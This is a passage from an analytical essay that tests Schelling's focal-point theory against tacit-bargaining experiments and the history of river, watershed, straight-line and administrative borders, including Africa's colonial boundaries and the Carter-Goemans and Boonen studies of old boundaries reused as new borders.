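Ignorance of the other side's preferences doesn't necessarily reduce this conflict. Governments often don't know how much the other side values a district, so they may not know whether they want different lines. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested the effect of such ignorance by showing some players only what the discs were worth to themselves. These players couldn't tell whether the other player wanted the same disc, and closeness was the only information they shared. Yet they claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew they were in conflict. They kept acting on their own payoffs, although this couldn't help them match.

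The newest experiment in this series, also by Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, is *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025). Players again claimed near discs significantly more often than far ones, and Isoni and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for team reasoning. But some players favoured by the positions did not take the advantage. Schelling worried about whether the disadvantaged side would accept a focal point, and it seems that the favoured side can also undermine one by being too modest.

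### An equal split as a rival

Land, unlike two discs worth 8 and 3, can usually be divided at least roughly equally. So when a river is off-centre, a line down the middle is an alternative focal point.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested a similar competition in 1992. Two players held four aces between them. The four aces together were worth £10, but a single ace was worth nothing. Each player wrote down a demand, and both got their demands if the total was £10 or less. A player with three aces had no more power than a player with one, since either could block the deal. But the three-to-one division of the aces suggested a split of £7.50 to £2.50.

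When both players held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When the aces were split three to one, only about half on each side did. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50. Those with three aces were more cautious than their cards justified, with 12% demanding £7.50 and 24% demanding £6. The uneven split of aces changed what people asked for, but £5 remained the most common demand.

Players favored equality even more when they could negotiate. Schelling had argued that focal points would still matter when players could talk, because a negotiation with a deadline has a last moment when neither side can reply to the other, and the game is then tacit again. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, gave players 90 seconds to bargain, with each player's current claims visible to the other. The players rarely left a disc unclaimed, and they tended to choose the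 most equal of the divisions that used every disc. Closeness influenced the result only when several of these divisions were equally good, and then it affected who got the larger share. This counts against Schelling's expectation that the same cues would guide both tacit and open bargaining.

As noted at the end of the previous section, it would count against Schelling if evenly matched parties ignored an off-centre river. These experiments suggest that they often would, if they can talk and can both see where the middle is. The second condition is hard to meet with land, because an equal division of a province could mean equal area, equal population or equal farmland, and each would produce a different line.

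### Two kinds of equality

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, studied a case with two equal splits. Two people at separate computer terminals exchanged messages and proposals to divide 100 lottery tickets by a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and if they didn't agree, both got nothing. Paying people in lottery tickets removes the effect of attitudes to risk, because someone who can only win or not win the prize will always want more tickets.

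One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Fifty tickets each would give them an equal chance of winning. Twenty tickets for the $20 player and eighty for the $5 player would be worth an average of $4 to each. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes, and whether both players knew who knew. Standard bargaining theories predict that these differences in knowledge won't matter, because the number of tickets and what happens without an agreement stay the same.

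*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth 1986) recounts that agreements clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player did not know the other player's prize. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared around 20–80. Whether the $20 player knew the $5 player's prize made little difference to where the agreements fell.

The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs that failed to agree.

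| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who knew | Players did not know who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

When only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player could be sure what the other knew, a third of the pairs failed to agree. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was so small, and Roth explains that a $5 player who asked for 80 tickets could not tell this doubt from a bargaining ploy. Among pairs with this uncertainty, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they agreed, but they failed to agree more often, and the two effects cancelled out.

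A preference for fairness could explain some of these results, but others are harder to explain that way. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this, the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger prize. According to Crawford, many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, and most of them accepted 50–50 anyway. Like B facing a focal river, they would have risked everything by insisting on a different split. They also could not say exactly what that split should be, because they didn't know the other prize.

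Roth and two colleagues had also run a version in 1981 with prizes in chips, which each player could privately exchange for money. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth, still settled close to 50–50. They could have made the same arguments about chips that other players had made about dollars, but presumably they didn't expect anybody to take those arguments seriously.

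If expectations decide between two equal splits, changing expectations alone should change the result. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, did this with 30 students, half with a prize of $40 and half with a prize of $10. Each student played 25 rounds. Two of the three groups unknowingly played the first 15 rounds against a computer, which led one group to expect a 20–80 division and the other to expect 50–50. Students in the third group played each other throughout. In the last ten rounds, everyone played real people and could see their opponent's results from five of the earlier rounds.

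In those last rounds, when players agreed, the $40 players got an average of 27.3% of the tickets in the first group, 49.7% in the second and 43.2% in the group without training. The differences did not change significantly over the ten rounds. Nine of 50 negotiations failed in each of the trained groups and 15 of 50 failed in the untrained one, but this difference was not significant.

The rules of the game explain why the training had such a lasting effect. Each player first stated a demand. If the two demands added up to more than 100 tickets, each then either repeated their demand or accepted the other's offer. Suppose a $40 player demanded 50 tickets and a $10 player demanded 80. By accepting, the $40 player would get 20 tickets for certain. Repeating the demand would be worthwhile only if the other player was more than 40% likely to give in. Someone who had just met 15 opponents who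 never gave in had no reason to expect that, so they accepted, which confirmed the other player's expectations for the next round.

### From discs and tickets to borders

These experiments involved students and small sums, and most of the players in the disc and label games chose once and never met again. Governments deal with their neighbours for decades. They also decide in groups, which may help. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found pairs deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close.

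For borders, the experiments suggest that salience should matter most when the available lines are worth nearly the same to each side. If two armies contest a valley evenly, the disadvantaged side gives up little by accepting a river at km 48. A river at km 36 may still be better than war for both armies, but the disadvantaged army would give up a lot by accepting it, so it has to be very sure that the other army will stop nowhere else. An off-centre line is more likely to hold if something besides its visibility indicates who should have what, as closeness did on the table in the experiments.

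Salience should also matter more when disagreement or delay is more harmful. In the river-and-ridge game, B needed to be 60% sure that A would mark the river when a clash left both sides with 0. If a clash leaves each side with 20, the river is only 20 better than a clash for B, while the ridge is 40 better, so B needs to be 67% sure. If a clash leaves each side with 30, B needs to be 75% sure. If it leaves each side with more than 40, B would rather clash than accept the river. When disagreement does less harm, both sides have more reason to hold out for the line they prefer, and fewer lines are acceptable to both. If war in the valley did each army as much harm as losing 5 km, instead of 15, only lines between km 45 and km 55 would be better than fighting, and the river at km 42 would no longer be an equilibrium.

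The two sides are more likely to settle on a conspicuous line when disagreement would be bad for them compared with the difference in what the two lines are worth to each side. Higher stakes alone don't have this effect, since tripling all the payoffs changes none of these percentages. Two armies losing men every day over a few kilometres of farmland should be quick to settle on a river. Two governments that disagree about an oilfield in an empty desert, and lose little by leaving the border undrawn for another twenty years, should be much less willing to accept a conspicuous ridge as the border.

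## Rivers, watersheds and straight lines as borders

In Schelling's map puzzle, the people who drew their line along the river gained only a better chance of matching. A government choosing a real border may also want a river to slow an invader or carry its trade. River borders therefore support Schelling's argument only to the extent that governments chose them because the rivers stood out.

A natural line can be easy to recognize, uniquely located or hard to cross, and these properties don't always go together. A line is easy to recognize if both sides pick it out on a map or on the ground. It is uniquely located if two surveyors working separately put it in the same place. It is hard to cross if it slows armies, traders or tax collectors.

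| Feature | Easy to recognize | Uniquely located | Hard to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large river | Yes | Only to within its width, and only until it moves | Often |
| Large lake | Yes | The shore is, but a line across the water isn't | Without boats |
| Watershed | In hills, but not on a plain | Usually | Only if it is also high ground |
| Highest peaks | Yes | Depends on which peaks count | Yes |
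| Parallel | On a map only | Yes, with good instruments | No |
| Desert | Yes | No | Yes |

A watershed is the line between land that drains into one river and land that drains into another. Surveyors can find it by working out which way the water runs, even where a traveller would walk across it without noticing.

Two governments can more easily expect the same line if it is easy to recognize and has only one possible location. How hard the line is to cross only changes what it is worth to them.

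A famous geographical feature can leave the exact border undecided. Suppose two governments agree that a river 400 m wide will be their border for 100 km. If each takes the far bank as the line, both claim the same 40 km² of water and every island in it. Treaties therefore often specify the middle of the river or its deepest channel. Either rule works, but the negotiators have to choose one.

### A river that moved

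After their war of 1846–48, the United States and Mexico made the middle of the Rio Grande their border from the Gulf of Mexico to the El Paso area. The river there ran through soft ground and shifted south over the next two decades, moving most during a flood in 1864. El Chamizal, a tract of about 600 acres that had been on the Mexican side, ended up north of the river, and the city of El Paso grew onto it.

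Both governments still accepted the river as the border, but they disagreed about where the border ran after the river had moved. In 1884 they adopted an old legal distinction, under which the border moves with a river that gradually wears away one bank and builds up the other, but stays in the old bed if the river suddenly cuts a new one. At the Chamizal, the river seemed to have moved in both ways.

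In 1911 an arbitration commission divided the tract along the course the river had followed before the 1864 flood. The United States rejected the award, partly on the ground that nobody could locate that course any more. The dispute lasted until 1963, when the two governments agreed that Mexico would get most of the tract. Engineers then put the river into a concrete channel along the new line.

"Follow the water" and "keep the old line" are both natural rules, but here each favoured a different country. The Rio Grande was as easy to recognize after the flood as before it, but the governments could no longer tell from it where the border ran. They still kept a river border, though they had to move the river to do so. A surveyed line through the streets would have divided the land just as well, but people would have found it harder to see and easier to cross.

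### Highest peaks and dividing waters

In 1881 Argentina and Chile agreed that most of their border would follow the highest peaks of the Andes that divide the waters. Along much of the range this describes one line, because the main crest is also the watershed between the Atlantic and the Pacific. But it describes two lines in Patagonia, where several rivers rise east of the highest peaks and cut through the mountains to the Pacific, so the watershed lies well to the east of the crest.

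Argentina argued for the peaks and Chile for the watershed. Both features were conspicuous and appeared in the treaty, and each gave more land to the country that argued for it. Curzon, too, treated the crest and the watershed as roughly interchangeable.

The Argentine explorer Francisco Moreno also showed that a watershed can move. In 1898 his workers shifted the continental divide by digging a channel that made the Fénix River drain towards the Atlantic instead of the Pacific.

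The two governments asked the British Crown to arbitrate, and in 1902 it drew a line between their claims. In 1994 an international tribunal was still deciding where part of the line ran, near the lake Laguna del Desierto.

Schelling's parachutists went to the house when their map showed one house and many crossroads. The Patagonian border is more like a map with one house and one crossroads, where each parachutist has a good reason to expect the other at a different place. The wording agreed in 1881 described one line on the rough maps of the time, but two lines on more accurate maps. The negotiators may not have seen this problem, because few people had surveyed the southern Andes.

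### How often borders follow rivers

These disputes don't show how common river borders are or whether they usually cause trouble. Popelka and Smith (2020), in *Rivers as political borders*, measured how much of the world's borders follow large rivers. They combined a map of 2014 borders with a river map based mainly on satellite images, which reliably show rivers at least 30 m wide. They treated any stretch of border within 2 km of a river as a candidate. They then discarded very short and nearly straight stretches, which removed most of the places where a border only crosses a river, and corrected the rest by eye.

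| Level | Neighbouring pairs | Pairs with a river border | Share of pairs | Share of land-border length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 354 | 222 | 63% | 23% |
| States or provinces | 7,967 | 2,350 | 29% | 17% |
| Counties or similar districts | 104,259 | 14,808 | 14% | 12% |

A NASA article about the dataset gives slightly lower counts (219, 2,267 and 13,674 pairs) but the same shares of length. The first two percentages for countries differ widely because a pair counts even if a river forms only part of its border.

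Popelka and Smith's lengths are probably too low. An older database, which a researcher traced by hand from satellite images, includes smaller rivers and follows their bends more closely. On stretches of border that appear in both datasets, Popelka and Smith's lengths were shorter by a median of about 10%. Popelka and Smith also left out watersheds.

Comparing borders at different levels of government makes the 23% share less clear as support for Schelling. Two rival governments need a line that each can expect the other to accept, but two counties in the same country usually don't, because a higher authority can set the line for them. If governments chose rivers mainly to solve this bargaining problem, rivers should make up much more of the border between countries than between counties.

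Where large rivers are available, local borders follow them about as much as national borders do. Large rivers form 23% of national borders and 12% of county borders, but many counties have no large river to use. When Popelka and Smith looked only at units that contain one, the share rose to 22% for counties and 20% for states and provinces.

Rivers must therefore appeal as borders for reasons unrelated to bargaining between rivals. A clerk can describe a river border in a few words, and a farmer can tell which side he lives on. Bridges and ferries are also costly, so it makes sense to put a courthouse on each bank. Schelling's explanation could still hold for national borders, because if people everywhere are used to river borders, two governments have more reason to expect each other to propose one. But it needs better evidence than a count of river borders.

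Rivers form 43% of the length of national land borders in South America, 28% in North America, 23% in Africa, 21% in Europe and 16% in Asia. Popelka and Smith suggest that European colonial powers liked to divide poorly charted land along rivers, and that Asia has fewer river borders because European colonial influence was weaker there. They attribute India's many internal river borders to French and British mapmakers. But Europe's share is only slightly above Asia's. If the habit was European, it is much clearer in the land Europeans divided overseas than in Europe, perhaps because they recognized fewer older political lines there.

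### The claim that Africa's borders are straight lines

Africa is a good place to study in more detail because outside powers divided most of it within a few decades and left many records of how they did it. Officials in Europe are also reputed to have drawn its borders with a ruler. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) quote the economists Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski, who stated in 2011 that 80% of African borders follow lines of latitude and longitude.

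Paine and colleagues examined all 107 borders between neighbouring African territories as they stood around 1960. They identified each border's primary feature, meaning the one that made up the largest part of its length, though some borders had two.

| Primary feature | Share of all 107 borders |
|---|---|
| Rivers, lakes or their watersheds | 63% |
| Straight lines of any kind | 37% |
| Lines of latitude or longitude | 18% |
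| Other straight lines | 20% |

The 63% and 37% add up to 100% by coincidence. Borders with two primary features count twice, and mountains, roads and other local features are a separate category. The 63% here is also unrelated to the 63% of country pairs in the previous table, which includes any pair that shares a stretch of large river.

Paine and colleagues counted borders instead of measuring their length, and the two methods can give very different results. If seven river borders were 300 km each and three desert borders were 1,500 km each, rivers would be the main feature of 70% of the borders but only 32% of their total length (2,100 of 6,600 km). African desert borders tend to be long, so someone who had measured length could object that the 63% figure measures the wrong thing.

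The river data show that the 80% claim is wrong by length as well as by number. If parallels and meridians made up 80% of the length of Africa's borders, rivers could make up at most 20%. But Popelka and Smith found that large rivers alone make up 23%, and in the hand-traced database all rivers make up 30%. Straight lines of all kinds could still make up more than half of the length.

An older estimate did measure borders by length. Paine and colleagues report that in 1961 the geographer K. M. Barbour attributed 44% of border length to parallels and meridians, 30% to other geometric lines and 26% to natural features. He called these figures very approximate. He took them from a collection of treaties published in 1909, so he missed every later revision.

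In 1887, two years after the Berlin Conference that supposedly divided Africa, only 7% of the 107 borders had reached their final form. The median border was first drawn in 1891 and had its last major change in 1908. In 14 cases during the twentieth century, officials replaced a straight line with a local feature.

The Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, shows how this happened. Apart from stretches along the Congo River, its first borders were mostly straight lines. Officials later moved them to the Ubangi and Mbomou rivers in the north and west, and to Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi River in the east. Europeans first learned of Lake Kivu in 1894, so nobody at the Berlin Conference could have proposed it. The lake was already the edge of the kingdom of Rwanda and would have been an obvious line to anyone living there, but a meridian was the obvious choice for diplomats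 in Berlin because their map showed nothing else.

Straight lines survived mainly in deserts. Among the 27 African borders that lie largely in deserts, straight lines are the primary feature of 78%, compared with 24% of the other 80. For parallels and meridians alone, the figures are 41% and 10%. According to the African Economic History Network's *African Borders*, about 3.5 features determine the typical African border, so even a border with long straight stretches may run from a river to a town to a hill.

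This pattern fits Schelling's argument fairly well, since a parallel stands out when there is no river, lake or town to compete with it. Paine and colleagues give a second reason for it: colonial powers rarely thought desert land was valuable. An official who doesn't care exactly where a border goes has little reason to pay for an expedition to find a better one. Both explanations predict straight lines in deserts, so testing them against each other would require land that was valuable but featureless, or worthless but full of landmarks.

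### Landmarks or prizes

Paine and colleagues describe the division of Africa as a coordination problem, much like the one facing the two armies in the valley, and conclude that major rivers and lakes served as focal points.

They tested part of this by dividing Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 km across at the equator, and checking which contained a border. This is more informative than counting river borders, because it includes places where a border could have gone but didn't.

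| What the square contains | Chance of a border without it | Chance of a border with it |
|---|---|---|
| One of Africa's ten longest rivers | 14.2% | 31.3% |
| One of Africa's ten largest lakes | 14.4% | 50.0% |
| The edge of a precolonial state | 14.2% | 23.8% |

Squares that lay entirely inside a precolonial state had a border 6.6% of the time, compared with 16.0% for other squares. The boundaries of ethnic groups without a state made no difference. This may be because such groups often had no clear territorial limits for Europeans to learn about, so the lines anthropologists later mapped were no use to negotiators.

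The river and lake results are large, but they don't show that rivers mattered as landmarks. Colonial governments also wanted rivers to transport goods by boat between the coast and the interior. A border down the middle of a river gives both sides access to the water, so two governments that both insisted on access could end up with a river border without either one looking for a conspicuous line. Germany acquired the Caprivi Strip, a long, narrow corridor that is still part of Namibia, to gain access to the Zambezi.

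The Nile and the Niger suggest that a river's value strongly affected whether it became a border. Both are as conspicuous as any river in Africa, yet neither forms much of a border. The Niger forms only the short border between Benin and Niger, which were both French colonies, and only the watershed of the Nile is used as a border. Britain wanted exclusive control of both rivers and came close to war with France over them in 1898. A border along either river would have meant sharing it, which Britain was prepared to fight to prevent, so neither river could have become a focal line.

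Water of any kind, including watersheds, is the primary feature of 63% of African borders, but major rivers and lakes are the primary feature of only 23%. So roughly 40% of the borders mainly follow smaller rivers, smaller lakes or watersheds. Some of these small rivers may have been useful for trade, but boats can't travel along a watershed. It seems more likely that the negotiators wanted a line both sides could identify.

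Some of these borders were not negotiated between rivals. The British South Africa Company ruled both banks of the Zambezi and made the river the line between what became Zambia and Zimbabwe. France drew many borders between its own colonies. Like county lines, such borders show that administrators find rivers convenient, but they are weak evidence about bargaining. A sharper test of Schelling's idea would compare borders between two empires with borders inside one. If rivals depend on focal points more than administrators do, borders between empires should follow conspicuous features more often, even after accounting for how valuable each river was.

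### Which stretches governments dispute

A focal line should also be easier to keep, because each side can see what the other would give up or take by moving it. Goemans and Schultz (2017), in *The Politics of Territorial Claims*, asked why African governments after independence claimed some border areas and not others. They mapped the disputed and undisputed stretches of each border and compared them.

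Earlier studies often treated a pair of countries as the unit of analysis, which can hide which kind of line is in dispute. Suppose two countries share a border that follows a river for 500 km and a straight line for another 500 km, and one of them claims land along the straight part. A dataset of country pairs would record a disputed border that is half river, even though nobody disputes the river. Recording each segment separately would show that only the straight line is disputed. It would also let researchers compare stretches of the same border, where the two governments, their armies and their general relations are the same.

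Goemans and Schultz found that governments were significantly less likely to dispute border segments that followed clear, well-established features such as rivers and watersheds. They were more likely to dispute segments where colonial powers had changed the border. Military power and natural resources had only a minor effect on where governments made claims.

The first result supports Schelling, although it could have more than one cause. Governments can honestly disagree about where a straight line runs through unsurveyed land, but a river leaves much less room for disagreement. They might therefore leave river borders alone because the location is clear, and not because a river is a more natural place to stop. If so, a straight line with a pillar every kilometre should be about as safe as a river, whereas the river should still do better if its prominence matters in itself.

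When colonial officials moved a border from a straight line to a river, they gave it a feature that tends to discourage territorial claims, but they also left behind an older line that a later government could cite to support one.

Ethnic politics mattered more than any of these features. The segments at greatest risk divided an ethnic group that was politically powerful in an ethnically homogeneous country. Most people in Somalia, for example, are Somali, and many other Somalis live across the borders in Ethiopia and Kenya. After independence in 1960, Somali governments claimed those areas, and in 1977 Somalia invaded Ethiopia to take one of them. Long stretches of these borders are also straight lines, so we can't tell from Somalia alone which cause was stronger, and the comparison across many segments is better evidence.

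We would expect this ranking from the experiments with unequal payoffs. A government whose supporters have relatives on the far bank may value a border beyond the river far more than one along it. A river can discourage a government from making a claim it has little to gain from, but it will do less to stop a claim that wins elections or keeps a ruler in power.

### Did people find natural frontiers or make them?

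Governments often describe river and mountain borders as "natural", but African records show that they used the word selectively. In the 1890s Germany pressed the Congo Free State to replace the straight border between them with one along Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi River, arguing that borders should respect natural and ethnic frontiers. The change also gave Germany more of Rwanda. A historian quoted by Paine and colleagues says that Germany and Britain championed natural boundaries at least partly because it was to their advantage.

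Africans could use the same argument. In 1922 Britain and Belgium proposed a line through former German East Africa that cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda, because Britain wanted the land for a railway. Rwanda's ruler, Belgian officials and the Catholic Church successfully campaigned to replace it with the "natural frontier" of the Kagera River. The river became the border because an organized group wanted the land on one side of it and could point to a line that outsiders would recognize.

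Of the 67 African borders that mainly follow water, 31 were also influenced by a precolonial state. In those 31 cases, people had often used the river or lake as a boundary before any European saw it. A German negotiator who proposed Lake Kivu as a border appealed to both a feature of the landscape and a precedent.

France had used the idea of natural frontiers much earlier. Popelka and Smith, drawing on the historian Peter Sahlins, describe how eighteenth-century French political leaders promoted *limites naturelles*, the idea that rivers were natural and just boundaries. This helped to justify French expansion, since a government that has not yet reached a river can present an advance as a return to its proper limits.

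France and Spain disagreed about where their border lay, even though the Pyrenees are high, continuous and hard to cross, and so seem a stronger case of a frontier that people simply found. In the Treaty of the Pyrenees of 1659, the two crowns agreed that the mountains that had anciently divided Gaul from Spain would divide their kingdoms. Their commissioners met the next year to locate the border, but could not agree which mountains the treaty meant.

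The difficulty was greatest in Cerdanya, a broad upland valley in the eastern Pyrenees. Its river, the Segre, flows south into Spain, so a border along the watershed would have left the valley Spanish. France wanted part of it, and the commissioners divided it by counting villages. Further west, the Aran valley drains north into France, yet it stayed Spanish. Everyone could recognize the Pyrenees as the frontier, but that did not settle how to allocate the valleys inside them.

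The treaty also did not produce an exact line. The two kings could use the Pyrenees as a focal point long before there was a precise border for surveyors to follow. For two centuries people knew broadly which villages belonged to which kingdom, but neighbouring communities kept quarrelling over pastures and water. France and Spain fixed the whole border and marked it with numbered stones only after a series of treaties between 1856 and 1868, a few decades before most African borders took their final form.

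The commissioners agreed to give France 33 villages in Cerdanya. Spain kept Llívia, in the middle of them, by arguing that it was legally a town and not a village. It is still Spanish, and French territory surrounds it.

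## Former administrative boundaries as new borders

Governments have settled much longer borders than Llívia's on legal or administrative grounds. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its fifteen republics became separate countries, and the administrative boundaries between them became international borders.

An administrative boundary is a line that divided provinces, counties or colonies before it became, or was proposed as, an international border. The political scientists Carter and Goemans argue in *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011) that most new borders follow such lines, for roughly the reasons Schelling gave for rivers and parallels.

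### Administrative, ethnic and defensible lines

Two governments that must agree on a border have the same bargaining problem as the two armies in the valley. They then have a coordination problem for as long as the border lasts, because police, tax officials, farmers and traders on both sides have to treat the same line as the edge of the country. According to Carter and Goemans, an administrative boundary helps with both problems. It is simple, both sides already know it, and it is easy to put into effect because courts, police districts and land registers already end there.

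People who reject administrative boundaries usually propose borders that separate nations or that an army could defend. Suppose the 100 km valley from the earlier example has a county line at km 46. People of the western nation make up 90% of the population at the western end, and their share falls steadily to 10% at the eastern end. They stop being a majority at km 50, so the ethnic line falls there. But if the eastern government's census finds four percentage points fewer of them everywhere, perhaps because it counts language while the western census counts religion, its ethnic line falls at km 45. Each government can justify its own figure, whereas the county line doesn't depend on either census. The ethnic line wouldn't separate the two nations well either. With a border at km 50 and an evenly spread population, 30% of the people on each side would belong to the other nation.

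Negotiators faced this difficulty after the First World War, when they tried to draw much of Europe's map along ethnic lines. *Borders in dispute* (Boonen, 2015), a doctoral thesis on how diplomats draw borders, describes how the negotiators used language censuses, maps of population density and local votes, some of which included people who had fled. Members of the Commission on Polish Affairs justified giving Upper Silesia to Poland by pointing out that about 65% of its people spoke Polish. But when the inhabitants voted in 1921, about 60% chose Germany, and the Allies divided the region.

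Defensible lines are poor focal points because, as in Curzon's example of mountain passes, the best line for defence is different for each side.

Negotiators who want an ethnic border often have to assemble it from administrative units, because censuses report their figures by district. When the British lawyer Cyril Radcliffe divided Punjab and Bengal between India and Pakistan in 1947, mainly by religion, he used census figures and followed district and subdistrict boundaries in many places. Boonen counts the result as a new border, but a researcher who accepts county lines as precedents could count much of it as an old one.

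### What Carter and Goemans found

Carter and Goemans collected data on borders created by secession, partition or force in the twentieth century. They checked each one for a precedent, meaning a still-known earlier boundary that a present border or claim can be tied to. International, provincial and county boundaries all qualified, and a new border counted as a match if at least 85% of it followed one.

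In a 2009 draft of the article, 40 of 53 borders created by secession matched a precedent (75%), as did 66 of 107 transfers of territory through conflict (62%) and 46 of 80 transfers that created no new state (58%). The published version keeps the 85% threshold and the main conclusions, but some counts may have changed.

Few new borders would match a former boundary by chance. If two armies settled on a 500 km line without regard to old maps, it would have to follow a former boundary for 425 km to count as a match. So the figures are good evidence that old lines influence new ones. They are weaker evidence that old lines are chosen over ethnic or defensible ones, because a single border can be all three.

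According to the draft, governments later disputed 42 of 98 matching borders (43%) and 34 of 49 others (69%). Carter and Goemans also estimated the chance of a militarized dispute, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. Where there was a minority at the border, the estimate was 0.462 without a precedent and 0.254 with one, a reduction of 45%.

They argue that a truly new line disrupts existing habits. They cite farmers on the French-Spanish border who kept working land that a revision had put on the other side, which contributed to disputes between the two governments. An old provincial line causes fewer such incidents because people have already arranged their lives around it.

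### Problems with the inference

Soviet and Yugoslav successor states account for 19 of the 40 matches among secessions, and Estonia appears twice for 1991. Without those 19, the count is 21 of 34, or 62%, the same share as for transfers through conflict. The 19 were also not separate decisions. In December 1991, for example, eleven Soviet republics signed a single declaration at Alma-Ata in which they recognized each other's existing borders. If each of the two break-ups counts as one decision, 23 of 36 secessions match (64%). Most secessions still followed old lines, but the 40 matches reflect fewer than 40 separate decisions.

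The Soviet cases also make it harder to compare administrative lines with ethnic ones. Stephan Rindlisbacher's book *Borders in Red*, the subject of CEU Review of Books' *The Borders of Diversity*, examines how early Soviet officials drew territorial and ethnic boundaries. This process, which they called national delimitation, gave many republics borders that roughly followed where different nationalities lived. When two such republics became independent, the border between them was therefore both an administrative line and roughly an ethnic one.

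The best test is a place where the recognized border differs from the line where opposing forces stopped. Separatists controlled Transnistria, in Moldova, and Nagorno-Karabakh, in Azerbaijan, for decades, yet foreign governments continued to recognize the boundaries of the old Soviet republics. This is strong evidence that administrative lines influence which borders outsiders recognize. It is much weaker evidence about where forces stop, since the forces in these two places stopped somewhere else.

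Korea and Vietnam count as failures in the data because the lines that divided them did not follow earlier boundaries. But the line in Korea followed the 38th parallel, and the 1954 line in Vietnam was near the 17th. Schelling considered parallels focal too, so these cases are evidence against Carter and Goemans's claim about old boundaries but not against his. Conversely, a new border that follows an old one can be weak evidence for Schelling if the old line was a county boundary that only a few officials could have found.

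The comparison of later disputes has two weaknesses. A border drawn in 1920 had most of a century to become disputed, while one drawn in 1991 had far less time, and nearly half of the secession matches come from the Soviet and Yugoslav break-ups. The raw figures of 43% and 69% don't adjust for this, though it can be done with a statistical model that follows each border year by year.

The other weakness is that new states matched precedents more often than other cases did, and they may have avoided disputes for unrelated reasons, such as having small armies. When the draft's statistical model accounts for whether a border belongs to a new state, the estimated effect of precedents on disputes becomes weaker, with a p-value of 0.09. This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive, because if precedents made no difference, chance would still produce an effect at least this large about 9%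 of the time.

### A larger dataset with the opposite result

Boonen later tested the same idea on 446 territorial changes and found that borders along existing lines were, if anything, more dangerous than other borders. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Carter and Goemans | Boonen |
|---|---|---|
| Changes included | Secession, partition and force | Also decolonisation and peaceful transfers |
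| Share of the border that must follow an old line | 85% | 100% |
| Old lines that count | Any since 1648 | Only those in force at the time |
| Time allowed for later conflict | Unlimited | Mainly ten years |

In Boonen's data, a militarized dispute followed within ten years of 171 of 252 changes along existing lines (68%) and 105 of 179 changes along new ones (59%). After she controlled for military power, democracy, earlier conflict and other factors, the odds of a dispute were 1.88 times as high with existing lines. If the risk with a new line is 59%, this would raise it to about 73%, which is well short of the "almost twice as likely" she describes, because odds are not probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 0.997 (almost exactly no effect) to 3.55.

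Among new states, which are central to Carter and Goemans's argument, she found that almost the same share had a militarized dispute after keeping existing lines (71.2%) as after drawing new ones (70.6%). The gap was much larger for changes to countries' home territory, as opposed to their colonies, with disputes after 77% of the changes that kept existing lines and 55% of those that drew new ones.

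Her measure includes any militarized dispute between the two states, even one that didn't concern the border, such as a naval confrontation over fishing. But the gap for home territory remained, at 69% and 47%, when she used a separate dataset that covered only territorial disputes, so the inclusion of other disputes doesn't explain her result.

The kinds of change Boonen included may explain more of the result. If one country annexes all of another, the change follows existing borders exactly, and further fighting is likely whatever the borders look like. Governments may also fall back on existing lines when relations are too bad for them to agree on anything else. Boonen controlled for earlier conflict, but that is only a rough measure of how hostile two governments are.

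Some of her descriptive claims also need checking. She writes that only two of 29 new states after 1975 avoided an interstate dispute that killed more than 1,000 people a year. This is hard to believe, because Slovakia has never had such a dispute and isn't one of the two exceptions she names.

Her criticism of the 85% rule is more persuasive. A small departure from an old line can matter a lot if it puts a port or a holy site on the other side of the border. Carter and Goemans reply in the article that the exact threshold rarely affects how they classify a border. The best way to resolve the disagreement would be to take one set of borders and change the classification rules one at a time, starting with which kinds of territorial change to include. So far, the evidence that governments often reuse old lines is much stronger than the evidence that doing so keeps the peace.

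### The legal explanation

Uti possidetis is the legal principle that a new state keeps the administrative boundaries it had before independence, unless the parties agree otherwise. The Latin name comes from a Roman property rule and means roughly "as you possess, so may you possess." Spanish American governments used the principle in the nineteenth century, and African governments accepted their colonial borders in a declaration at Cairo in 1964. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali and held that the principle applies wherever a state gains independence. A European arbitration commission later applied it to the break-up of Yugoslavia.

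If governments follow administrative lines because the law requires it, salience explains less. Boonen's totals provide a rough test, because the legal rule, uti possidetis, applies to new states but not to land that one existing state takes from another. The table shows how many changes in each group followed existing lines completely.

| Period | New states | Other territorial changes |
|---|---|---|
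| 1900 to 1945 | 25 of 33 (76%) | 60 of 158 (38%) |
| 1945 to 1975 | 66 of 74 (89%) | 68 of 112 (61%) |
| After 1975 | 29 of 30 (97%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |

Three-quarters of new states kept existing lines even before 1945, when no general rule required it. The principle also can't explain why so many transfers between existing states followed old boundaries. But the share following existing lines rose to nearly 100% for new states after 1975 while it fell for transfers, as one would expect if the law had an effect of its own. The last row contains few cases, and most of the new states between 1945 and 1975 were colonies, so the trend may partly reflect which territories were becoming independent.

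Law and salience are also hard to separate because a legal rule can create a focal point. A government may doubt that any court could enforce the rule and still expect its neighbour and everyone else to treat the provincial line as the default.

### Low cost

Keeping an old boundary saves money even when no one has to bargain over it. A new government that keeps its provincial line doesn't have to move its courts, retrain its tax officials or survey the countryside. A single ruler dividing an empire between two sons might choose the same line for these reasons, just as county lines follow rivers even when no rival governments are involved.

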